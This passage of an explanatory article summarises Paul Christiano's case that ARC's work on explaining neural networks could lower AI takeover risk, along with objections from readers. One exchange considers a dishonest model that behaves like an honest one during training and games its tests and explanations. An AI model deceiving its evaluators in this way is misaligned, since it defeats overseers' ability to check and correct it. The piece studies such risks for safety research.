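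Another commenter replied that their own software had already calculated the accuracy of AlgZoo's 432-parameter network from its weights. The result, 0.953019, exactly matched the figure from sampling. The code is private, and the exact match is a reason for caution, because sampling would need tens of billions of runs to be reliable to six decimal places. With fewer runs, two independent estimates would probably differ slightly, so the software may have sorted the errors in a sample instead of deducing how often they occur.

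### Whether success would make AI safer

Christiano's last step is to argue that working explanations would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. If developers knew why a model's answers were accurate in training, they could predict when its answers would stop being accurate. He is confident of this step after thinking about alignment for a long time, but doesn't expect it to be obvious to others.

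He thinks ARC's work over the next few years would cut takeover risk by a couple of per cent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. This estimate combines the roughly 10% chance he gives ARC's most ambitious goals with some smaller benefits. Success could still have a large benefit. If it cut takeover risk by 40%, and half of the 10% chance depended on ARC doing the work now, the expected reduction would be 2% of the original risk. He argues that this is still an exceptional return for such a small group.

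A commenter on the return post objected that alignment can't be determined from a model's computation. Whether an employee has done what a manager wanted depends on the purpose of the request, what the manager misunderstood and how the work affected other people. Similarly, an AI that follows an instruction literally might be helpful in one situation and negligent in another, even if it performs the same computation in both. A complete account of the computation wouldn't show which parts of it matter to people.

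Christiano partly answers this objection in his replies to other readers. He doesn't expect an explanation to contain a statement like "the model is not trying to play chess well". Instead, someone would ask how likely the model is to win, and the estimate would be lower in games where it isn't trying. People therefore have to supply the question, and ARC's methods would only help answer it. The commenter accepted that explanations could give strong assurance on limited questions, such as whether a system had accessed forbidden data. The objection applies more strongly to the part of ARC's plan that Winer called neglected, deciding what good behaviour is in general.

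Another reader asked why a model that games its tests wouldn't learn to game the explanations as well. Christiano replied that a dishonest model can behave in training just as an honest one would, so no score based on that behaviour can tell them apart. A score based on how the model works could penalise the dishonest model for what it would do elsewhere. He said ARC would have to check that its methods still worked against a model that was deliberately seeking a low loss. ARC does not yet have such a method to check.

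A third reader thought ARC's plan was just another way of shaping how models generalise, a group of methods that Christiano had said might all fail together. Christiano answered that most of those methods adjust the training process in the hope that good behaviour carries over to new situations, whereas ARC wants to include the new situations in what it trains for. But he conceded that ARC would still rely on learned models of the real world, which would have to generalise correctly. ARC's approach would therefore be less likely to fail along with the other methods, but it could still fail with them.

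One commenter also pointed out a possible downside, which is that compact explanations of how AI systems do difficult things could help developers build more capable systems more cheaply. Christiano's estimate of a couple of per cent doesn't include a separate figure for this.

If ARC learns within the 6 to 12 months Christiano gave that its agenda has failed, the reason will probably be that it can't explain neural networks even in well-defined computational settings. He expects that an agenda bound to fail would probably fail there too. Even if ARC succeeded there, it would still have to handle real-world data, work out what to align a model to, and solve its example problem of telling whether a diamond is still in a vault.
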